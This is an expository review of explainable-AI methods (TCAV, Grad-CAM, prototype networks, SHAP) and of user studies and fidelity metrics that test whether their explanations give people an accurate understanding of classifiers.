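People who read a TCAV score correctly can still form a false belief, because the concept vector behind it may be unstable or represent something other than its label. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

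Using more random pictures only partly solves this problem. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, ten times as many pictures cut the variance of the vector to a tenth, but in most of their experiments the variance of the score stayed about the same. They attribute this mainly to pictures for which S is close to zero. A tiny change in the vector can flip S from positive to negative, and the score depends only on the sign. Averaging many runs does solve the problem, since the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. Been Kim and colleagues had recommended this from the start, so the problem mostly affects people who run TCAV once.

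Averaging doesn't help if every run measures the wrong thing. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) used artificial pictures of coloured shapes so that they knew which concepts a network needed. In one version, every red shape was a triangle. The network learned to detect striped triangles, a class that didn't depend on colour. TCAV still gave "red" a high score, because the vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions.

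Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for "red" was misleading, because the network classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly. They are probably right, but that result only shows that the network did not need red. Red was also evidence of a triangle in this data, so the network could have used it and still classified the striped triangles correctly. A picture of a red striped square would be a better test.

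The direction of a concept's influence can depend on the layer too. For one class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in another. Nicolson and colleagues found that in 14% of the combinations of concept and class for photographs, and 23% for the artificial shapes, the effect in at least a quarter of the layers was in the opposite direction to the effect in the others. A vector can also represent "stripes on the left", rather than stripes in general, if most of the example pictures have their stripes there.

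These problems may be worse with specialist concepts. When Nicolson and colleagues built vectors for signs that doctors look for in skin cancer, the classifiers separated pictures with the sign from random pictures only 50% to 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Using pictures that experts had marked as lacking the sign, instead of random ones, raised this to 60% to 75%. At that accuracy, a vector labelled "irregular streaks" may represent very little, but a doctor who sees the label will assume that it represents irregular streaks.

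### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested how people use visual explanations to judge individual predictions. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in all, covering four explanation methods. Most of the studies used pictures of 200 bird species or of everyday objects from ImageNet. Participants did not see the names of the predicted classes, and most could not have identified the birds anyway, so they had to rely on the explanations.

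In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was right. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on birds, they believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Sunnie Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust predictions. The study doesn't fully establish this, because it had no group without explanations. The researchers argue that such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the task also left out class names. But some people tend to say yes when they are unsure, which could account for part of the 67.2%. A firmer finding is that the heatmaps barely helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, since the two figures differ by only 5.2 percentage points.

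In the distinction task, people saw four possible answers side by side, each with its own heatmap, and picked the one they thought was correct, so they couldn't simply accept every answer. People using Grad-CAM picked the correct bird 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would have given 25%.

Participants also guessed which of the four answers the model had chosen. When the model was wrong, they guessed its answer correctly 53.6% of the time, twice as often as they identified the correct bird. So participants learned something about the model from Grad-CAM, but it did not help them correct the model's mistakes. This fits the argument by Chen and colleagues that people can't tell from a model's explanations where it is wrong unless they already know something about the task.

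Participants still valued explanations, even though the explanations had often failed to help them. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Grad-CAM and TCAV are post hoc methods, so their explanations can always differ from what the model does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should avoid this problem by using models they can read. Like Afroogh and colleagues, she reasons that a post hoc explanation can't match its black box everywhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and users don't know which cases those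 are.

Rudin adds that an explanation can predict a model's answers while describing the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to the outputs of COMPAS, a secret system that US courts use to estimate whether people will reoffend, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She says saliency maps leave out the reasons altogether. In her example, a pictured husky's map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute".

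Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data with meaningful columns, such as loan applications. In a 2018 contest on credit scoring, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but readable models performed just as well. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

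Rudin also suggests why this might be common. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and she calls this group the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models. This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular problem, and Rudin accepts that finding one can take a lot of work.

For images, her main example is ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are patches from the training pictures. It might call a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows it trained on:

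score for a class = Σ_j w_j · s_j

Here s_j is the greatest similarity between prototype j and any part of the new picture, and w_j is the prototype's weight. These matches are the model's actual calculation, so they can't differ from it the way a surrogate can.

### How readable are they?

Besides Grad-CAM, *HIVE* covered ProtoPNet and two other image models designed to be readable, BagNet and ProtoTree. BagNet scores small patches of the picture separately and adds the scores, so its heatmap shows everything that goes into the total. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the picture contains that step's prototype. The table shows the results for birds.

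| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct answer from four, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct answer from four, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

People who saw BagNet or ProtoPNet explanations were better at doubting wrong predictions than people who saw Grad-CAM, though they still believed more than half of them. In the distinction task, people did worse with all three readable models than with Grad-CAM when the prediction was right. The methods differed in their underlying models and in how the researchers presented them, so the table doesn't give a reliable ranking. It does show that most people can be unable to judge a result even when the explanation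 is the model's real calculation.

BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so people only had to pick the reddest of four maps to find its answer. They picked the right map 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the maps for the leading classes looked too similar.

Prototype models often don't measure similarity the way people judge it. Participants in *HIVE* rated how alike the matched patches looked, and their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's own scores (0.06) and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. A deep network calculates the similarity in a way nobody can read. So people can see which patches ProtoPNet matched and how much each match counted, but not whether a match rests on colour, texture or something no person would notice. Saliency maps are hard to use because they leave out the same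 information.

The explanations from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree also overwhelmed people in pilot studies, because ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species and ProtoTree has 511 decision points. Sunnie Kim and colleagues therefore hid ProtoPNet's scores and weights, and asked people to make only the last two decisions in ProtoTree. Participants understood decision trees in general, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly, but they had trouble judging whether a prototype was present in the picture. Experts with the full explanations and more time might do better.

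These results weaken Rudin's argument about images more than her argument about tabular data, where a three-rule model is short enough to read. Even with tabular data, being able to read a model is not always enough to predict its output. In the apartment-pricing experiments, people who saw an eight-feature formula predicted its output no better than people who didn't. Rudin's argument also rests partly on troubleshooting, but *HIVE* tested only whether people could judge single predictions.

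### Finding faults with prototypes

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish, Rudin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on troubleshooting. The researchers added a coloured square to the training pictures of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet that learned to rely on the squares. They asked 31 people from a crowdsourcing site to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. After each removal, the software quickly switched to another model of similar accuracy that did not use that prototype.

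People removed 80.8 prototypes on average, in about 34 minutes, and the model's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. So laypeople can use prototypes to repair a model, which is more than most studies of saliency maps have shown. But they knew exactly what to look for, and a bright square is even easier to recognise than snow. The number of prototypes removed also varied widely between people (standard deviation 44.6).

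The researchers themselves then inspected a model for skin cancer. Of its 21 prototypes, ten either did not focus on the diseased skin or repeated another prototype. When they removed nine of these, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software warned them against removing the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%, so the model depended on a prototype that looked like a mistake. Looking at the prototype can't show whether it reflects a spurious correlation that is also in the test data or captures something useful that the researchers could not see.

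Even a specialist may find only some prototypes meaningful. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated about 88% of a ProtoPNet's prototypes for malignant cases as good, but found only half of those for benign cases acceptable. One radiologist can't represent the whole profession, but the difference may arise because a patch can show a tumour's features, which a benign case may lack.

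*ProDG* (2026) tested whether people can match prototypes to a picture. Participants saw one set of prototypes for the classes the model favoured and another for random classes, and chose the set that matched the picture better. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet. This task is much easier than the one in *HIVE*, where people had to choose between the model's four leading candidates.

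*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing a mental model. It compared two groups of 25 people who watched an AI agent drive in a racing game. One group saw prototypes, which were example situations that stood for the agent's actions, and the other got no explanation. People who saw prototypes were better at anticipating when the agent would fail, and they did not report more confidence overall. This is encouraging, although the groups were small. A racing agent has only a few kinds of action, so people had far fewer prototypes to learn than the 2,000 in the bird model. Each prototype also showed a whole situation instead of a patch of feathers.

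## What do Shapley values say, and what do people take them to say?

The attribution scores that a loan applicant like Alex receives often come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017. SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Shapley proved that only this formula meets certain fairness conditions, and the proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal. But these conditions may not make sense for explaining a prediction, even if they do for dividing winnings.

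### Dividing the winnings

Suppose a game has d players, and v(S) is the amount that a group of players, S, can win without the others. The players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the winnings change when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

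The sum runs over all groups S that do not contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S have joined before i.

The payments always add up to what the whole team wins. They also satisfy three axioms:

- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get the same payment.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
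- **Additivity:** if the same people play two games, each person's payment for both together is the sum of their payments for each.

### Turning a prediction into a game

In SHAP, the players are the features, and v(S) is the output we would expect from the model if we knew only the features in S. If we know none of them, that is the average output. If we know them all, it is the prediction itself. The Shapley values therefore account for the gap between the two:

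f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

Alex scored 31 and received attributions of −9, −4 and +3. If the bank's average score is 41 and the other three facts contribute nothing, these attributions account for the ten-point difference between Alex's score and the average.

To calculate Shapley values for the review "not bad", we can represent a missing word by deleting it. The model's output is then 0.5 with neither word, 0.4 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad" and 0.8 with both. Adding "not" first lowers the output by 0.1, and adding it second raises the output by 0.7, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. Adding "bad" first lowers the output by 0.4, and adding it second raises the output by 0.4, so its Shapley value is 0. LIME gave the same two weights when it counted all samples equally, but the two methods usually differ on longer texts.

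An exact calculation needs v for every group of features. Six features have 64 groups, but 30 have more than a billion. A version called KernelSHAP therefore samples groups and fits a linear formula to them, as LIME does. It weights each group by

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. With six features, a group of one or five has a weight of 1/6, and a group of three only 1/36. These weights make the fitted formula reproduce the Shapley values, so the user has no kernel width to choose. The user (or the software) still has to decide what the model receives in place of a missing feature.

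### What replaces a missing feature?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that Shapley values are a poor general measure of how much features matter. Their mathematical case starts with this decision, because the bank's network cannot run on four facts out of six. There are two main ways to fill the gap:

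conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], with X_rest drawn without regard to x_S

The conditional version fills in values typical of people who share the known facts. The interventional version takes values from anyone.

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, giving 10 points for a high income and 0 for a low one. Half the applicants have high incomes and live in one postcode, and the other half have low incomes and live in another. The average score is 5, so a high earner's score is 5 points above average, and Shapley values explain that difference. The interventional version attributes all 5 points to income. The conditional version attributes 2.5 to income and 2.5 to postcode, because knowing an applicant's postcode reveals their income.

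Researchers disagree about whether the postcode should get any credit. Kumar and colleagues report that Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the output. Other researchers want to detect a feature's indirect influence, because lenders have used neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional values a catch-22. Conditional values require a model of how every group of features relates to the rest, which the network doesn't provide. Interventional values require running the network on impossible inputs, as LIME often does. For example, if one feature is always the product of two others in the training data, replacing its value with another person's breaks that relationship.

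Both drawbacks are real, but people can still choose between the two kinds of value based on what they want to know. An applicant who wonders whether moving house would help should see 0 for the postcode, and a regulator looking for a proxy for race should see 2.5. However, the chart doesn't show which kind of value it uses. Even the definition can mislead, because Lundberg and Lee defined KernelSHAP's values as conditional, but the software assumes that features are independent and so computes interventional values.

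### Adding a copy of a feature

Conditional values have a further problem when features overlap. Suppose features A and B are worth 6 together and nothing alone. Each completes the pair in half of the orders, so each gets 3. Now add C, an exact copy of B. Either B or C can complete the pair with A:

| Order of joining | Feature that completes the pair and gets 6 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
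| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A now gets 4, and B and C get 1 each. The model's predictions are the same for every real case, but A was as important as B before and is now four times as important. B and its copy C together get 2, less than B got alone. Kumar and colleagues imagine that B is a protected characteristic and C a neutral one that matches it perfectly. Two fairness audits of the same model would then give different figures if only one of them listed C.

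The arithmetic is right, and an auditor could restore the original 3 and 3 by counting B and C as one player. But columns in real data are rarely exact copies, so someone has to judge which ones to group. Interventional Shapley values avoid the problem if the model never uses C, because C then gets 0.

Christopher Frye and colleagues suggested in 2019 that users who know what causes what should average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues say that if B causes C, the copy, C, then gets nothing and A and B keep their original values. In our example, C does get nothing, but A and B keep their original values of 3 each only if C must come after A as well as B. If the only rule is that B comes before C, three orders remain, and A gets 4 and B gets 2. This supports Kumar and colleagues' wider objection that the method is sensitive to how much causal knowledge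 the user puts in.

### Equal shares of a product

For a linear formula with independent features, the Shapley value is easy to understand:

φ_i = w_i · (x_i − average of x_i)

If on-time payments have a weight of 0.4 and the average applicant pays 85% on time, someone who pays 70% on time gets 0.4 × (70 − 85) = −6.

If a model multiplies two independent features that each average 0, each feature's Shapley value is half of the output. The expected product is 0 when either feature is missing, so neither contributes anything without the other. With more such features, the output is still divided equally. For example, if x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and both features get 0.5. But adding 1 to x₂ would raise the output to 11, while adding 1 to x₁ would raise it only to 1.1.

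Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the additivity axiom, which suits additive models but has little justification for others. They conclude that Shapley values for non-additive models are as uninformative as equal shares would be for a linear model, at least to someone who wants to know which change would matter most. The example is correct but doesn't support such a broad conclusion. If both features averaged 1 instead of 0, the same inputs would get clearly different values, +4.95 and −4.95. Equal shares are also a sensible way to assign credit here, since removing either feature would reduce the product to zero. Still, analysts often rescale their data so that every column averages 0, and the problem could arise whenever they do.

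### A positive score is not advice

In the simplest example, a model uses one feature, x, to score people by f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of (x − 1)² is then 2, so the average score is 0. A person at x = 1 scores 2 and gets an attribution of +2. This is the highest possible score, so any change in x would lower it. But the person might see a positive number next to an above-average value and try to raise x further. At x = 2, the score would fall to 1.

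The attribution correctly explains why the score is above average, but it is a mistake to use it to decide what to change, as some of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed did with Alex's attribution. This mistake is easy to make because many real effects rise and then fall. For example, a bank might prefer applicants with two credit cards to those with none or ten.

Comparing the person with someone who got a good result, instead of with the average, helps only partly. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and only one of these combinations corresponds to the change the person would actually make. For example, in the phrase "not bad", the word "bad" has a Shapley value of 0, even though deleting it would halve the output.

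### Contrast and justification

Kumar and colleagues also compare Shapley values with what people want from explanations. They draw on a review by Tim Miller, who found that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may not match any real case. If a model gives every applicant either 0 or 100, the average might be 70, a score nobody received. Alex wants to know why the score is 31 rather than 50, but SHAP explains why it is 31 rather than the average of 41.

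People also select causes instead of listing them all. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation is necessary. Kumar and colleagues say that dividing the credit among the causes is fundamentally at odds with this preference, but whether it is depends on how many of the mutations the beetle has. Let v be 1 if the temperature and at least one mutation are present, and 0 otherwise. For a beetle with both mutations, this is the same game as the one with the copied feature, so the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, which is close to what people prefer. For a beetle with one mutation, the temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each, which does differ from people's preference.

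Organisations mostly use these explanations to decide whether a model is acceptable. This involves specific questions, such as whether someone made an error in processing the data, or whether accuracy would improve without a certain feature. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values may prompt people to investigate such questions but don't directly provide the answers. They fear that people will make up stories instead. Other researchers observed a company where managers judged a model useful because its top features matched their intuitions. When some features did not match, a data scientist told the managers that models use "a lot of complex math".

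### Choosing the game to fit the question

Defenders of Shapley values reply that many of these faults come from using the wrong value function. In 2020 Hugh Chen, Lundberg and two colleagues described the choice between interventional and conditional values as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and argued that it depends on the application. Merrick and Taly likewise let the user choose the cases for comparison. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compare eight versions of the Shapley value, and four of them show how the question changes with the replacement values:

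| Replacement for missing features | A question it suits |
|---|---|
| The average value of each feature | Why does Alex's score differ from that of a typical applicant? |
| Values from any applicant (marginal) | Which facts does the model respond to? |
| Values from applicants who share the known facts (conditional) | What does each fact reveal about the likely score? |
| Values from applicants with a chosen result (filtered conditional) | Why was Alex refused when others were approved? |

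This is a good answer to the dispute over postcodes and partly answers the objection about contrast, but it doesn't turn the numbers into advice about what to change. It also helps only people who know which version they are looking at, and they can't tell that from a list of bars with plus and minus signs.

### Can an irrelevant feature come first?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use logic to argue against SHAP. They look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. They then construct models for which Shapley values conflict with this definition.

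One of their models works like an alarm with a power switch and three sensors. It sounds only if the switch is on and exactly two sensors are on. Suppose the switch and all three sensors are on, so the alarm is silent. The three sensors guarantee the silence by themselves, so the switch is irrelevant. But if all 16 combinations of settings are equally likely, the switch has the largest Shapley value, at 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each sensor.

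Another model has a selector that determines which of two sensors the alarm reads. When everything is on, the selector is relevant because it and the sensor it points to together guarantee the result. But the selector's Shapley value is exactly 0, and a person who saw that would probably conclude that the model ignores the selector.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such cases exist for models with any number of features above a small minimum. They argue that attribution methods should therefore not be based on Shapley values. They note in the paper that the NeurIPS conference rejected it in 2023, and they recommend that readers look at the public reviews.

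The examples are correct, but the word "refutation" is too strong. Knowing that the switch is on doubles the chance of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8, so a positive score is a reasonable answer to what raises the output. Huang and Marques-Silva ask a different question, about what guarantees the output, and Shapley's formula can be used to answer that too. Let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the silence and 0 if they don't. Each sensor then gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. With this value function, irrelevant features always get 0 and relevant ones always get more than 0, because only a relevant feature can complete a guarantee. So the problem is using the average output as the value, at least for people who want to know what would guarantee a prediction.

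How often such conflicts occur in trained models is still unknown, because the proofs use specially constructed functions and assume that all inputs are equally likely. The word "importance" can mislead readers because it can mean either thing. Someone who assumes that the longest bar shows what decided the case would be wrong about the alarm.

### Data scientists with a tutorial

Data scientists should know better than most people what a SHAP chart means. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census records. Five got SHAP charts, and the other six got charts from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can see the whole model. Everyone also got a short tutorial.

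The researchers built six common problems into the task. On average, people noticed 2.5 of them, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. For one problem, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, as software might when filling in missing values with the average. The charts showed a spike at 38, but only four of the 11 people questioned it. One SHAP user checked the raw data, found the same pattern and concluded "All's good!" Only three people noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education, a realistic example of the copied-features problem.

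Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use and were no more likely to voice suspicions. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably. Some trusted the software because it was popular, and one of the 11 people in the first study had reasoned that a public tool "must be doing something right".

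People with GAM charts read them more accurately and with less effort than people with SHAP charts. The two tools explained different models, though both were about equally accurate. No group worked without charts, so the study can't show that SHAP made anyone's judgement worse. Most people did not read the charts correctly, even with a tutorial and some experience.

### Lay users who felt they understood

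In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether SHAP gives people without technical training an illusion of explanatory depth. They showed participants a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked values that lowered it. Participants could also load new requests or invent one and see what the model predicted. A moderator supervised 40 participants, and another 107, all crowd workers, took part alone.

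Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points. They then answered eight questions. In six, they estimated the risk that the model would predict for a new request, in bands of about 20 percentage points, and in the other two they picked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Finally, they saw how many they got right.

| Average self-rating | With moderator | Alone |
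|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the supervised group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the crowd workers got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. People had learned something, but much less than they thought.

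However, the crowd workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, so SHAP added only about 0.4 to a mostly existing illusion. Anyone might also lower their rating after a bad test result. The supervised group's drop after writing is better evidence, because they didn't yet know how they had done. But Meyers and colleagues found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things, and the crowd workers' ratings hardly changed at this stage. Everyone saw explanations before answering the eight questions, so the study can't show how much SHAP helped with prediction.

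Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, which showed how some of the mistakes arose. They understood that features interact but often misjudged by how much. Some assumed that each feature pushes the risk steadily in one direction, as in the example of the person at x = 1. When a borrower's number of dependents broke this pattern, they called the model illogical instead of revising their idea of it.

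Bar charts of feature importance seem to encourage such guesses even without SHAP. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* studied 200 people, 68% of whom correctly answered a question about what a chart of global importance showed. Many also inferred from the chart whether a feature raised or lowered the risk of disease, which it did not show, and they were more confident than those who recognised that the chart lacked this information. The models were simple and the charts matched them exactly, so the errors came from how people read the charts, not from poor fidelity.

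### Do people decide better with SHAP?

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps people tell correct alerts from false ones. In the first experiment, 102 students saw ten people whom a model had classified as earning over $50,000. They judged whether each classification was right, first with only the person's details and the model's confidence score, and then with a SHAP chart as well. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. A further test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more, which is stronger evidence than merely failing to find an effect.

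In the second experiment, 57 people judged predictions about students' grades in mathematics, based on 13 features. SHAP again made no significant difference, but it changed what people thought about. For one student, 2 of the 20 people without SHAP mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 with it. Weerts and colleagues also cite a 2014 experiment in which Shapley-based explanations helped people predict a model's output, which is a different task from judging its predictions.

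Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as loans and financial transactions. They saw the model's score with either one of the eight kinds of Shapley value or no explanation. None of the eight made their decisions significantly more accurate. But the estimates are imprecise. For the version that scored best, the standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of a correct decision to a rise of about 70%.

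Several versions did raise people's confidence in their decisions. With conditional values, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 58% greater than with no explanation. With marginal values, a common interventional version, they were 11% greater, which was not statistically significant. The paper's figures show increased confidence for only some versions, although its summary says that explanations "consistently" increased it. The figures also suggest that the choice of version, a technical detail most users never hear about, can affect how sure they feel, but the study compared each version only with no explanation, not with the other versions.

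*ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports an earlier study by the same team in which people understood LIME or SHAP charts better with a summary written by ChatGPT. The paper treats understanding as partly a matter of each user's perception, so this is weak evidence that people's mental models became more accurate. A fluent summary could also repeat a misreading of the chart and make it more convincing.

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts considered whether explanations would meet the GDPR's requirements. Some found the SHAP chart useful, others found it confusing, and two called it potentially misleading. One thought customers could "contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because they would at least know where to ask further questions. That is a more modest use for SHAP than giving people a mental model. For example, the chart could prompt Alex to check the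 bank's record of late payments, even if Alex doesn't know what the −9 means.

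## Do fidelity scores and user ratings show that people have understood?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually judge an explanation method by computing how closely its explanations match the model or by asking users whether the explanations were clear and trustworthy. These measures can replace such tests only if explanations that score well on them reliably give people an accurate mental model.

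### Computing fidelity

Nobody can look up the correct explanation of a neural network's output, so researchers estimate fidelity indirectly. Perturbation scores measure how the output changes when parts of the input change. To get a deletion score, software blanks out the pixels of a picture, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should collapse early. An insertion score reverses this. The software starts from a blank picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so confidence should rise early. The degradation score compares two orders of deletion:

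degradation score = average over i of [ p(without the i least important parts) − p(without the i most important parts) ]

Here p is the model's confidence in its original answer. Faithful heatmaps should get a positive score and random ones a score near zero.

Localisation scores instead compare the heatmap with a region that is known or assumed to matter, such as a tumour that a radiologist has outlined. The pointing game checks whether the hottest pixel lies inside the region. Relevance mass is the share of the heat that does:

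relevance mass = heat inside the region / total heat

Suppose a heatmap for the wolf classifier puts 90% of its heat on the snow and 10% on the animal. Scored against an outline of the animal, the heatmap has a relevance mass of only 0.1 and fails the pointing game. But it correctly shows what the model relies on, and blanking out the snow would make the "wolf" prediction collapse. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that localisation scores penalise faithful heatmaps whenever a model relies on context. A method that always highlighted the animal would get a perfect score whatever the model did.

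Perturbation scores avoid this problem, but like LIME, they run the model on unrealistic inputs. The model's confidence may fall just because a half-blank picture is unusual. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that some existing scores hardly distinguished real attribution methods from a random choice of pixels. The score also depends on whether the software replaces pixels with grey, blur or noise, much as Shapley values depend on what replaces a missing feature.

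### When the scores disagree

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to recognise three kinds of brain tumour in MRI scans. They trained one version normally. For the other, they added a training goal that favours heatmaps that stay consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. They then scored both versions' Grad-CAM heatmaps:

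| Score | Better if | Normal training | With consistency goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | higher | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Relevance mass | higher | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion | higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions | higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, but the perturbation scores showed no consistent gain in fidelity. One score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same, and the changes were smaller than the variation between groups of patients.

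Both versions identified the tumour correctly more than 93% of the time, although most heatmaps had their hottest point outside it. The heatmaps may have been wrong, or the networks may have used evidence from elsewhere in the scan. Earlier research had shown that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so a heatmap that moves onto the tumour could even be less faithful.

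Synthetic data avoid some of this uncertainty, because researchers decide which part of the input distinguishes the classes. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) hid a pattern in eight sets of artificial time series (sequences of measurements). In each set, the pattern was longer or stronger in one class than in the other. Heatmaps for that class got better localisation scores in seven of the eight sets, while heatmaps for the other class got better degradation scores in six. Within each class, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

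Even here, the known region may not be the right answer. If a line jumps to a higher level and stays there for a while, a model may need only the jump. A heatmap that marked only the jump would then be faithful but would score badly if the known region covered the whole raised section.

### Does a more faithful heatmap help people?

Comparisons of real explanation methods have found little connection between fidelity scores and what people learn. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between these scores and how well people predicted a model. *HIVE* found almost no correlation between people's ratings of similarity and the scores of one prototype model. But real methods also differ in how sharp, sparse or cluttered their pictures look, which could hide an effect of fidelity.

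In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore varied only the fidelity. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw wandering lines of 200 points. Each line contained a 30-point feature, a peak in Class A and a valley in Class B. The rest of the line had bumps of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to show them where the feature was. They had to work out for themselves that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

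The "AI" was simulated and always followed this rule, so the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly. They made explanations worse by sliding the heatmap sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region. At 70%, for example, it covered 21 of the 30 correct points and 9 neighbouring ones. Each participant saw only one level of overlap. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

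| Overlap with the true region | Predictions correct (guessing: 50%) | Named the right pattern | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

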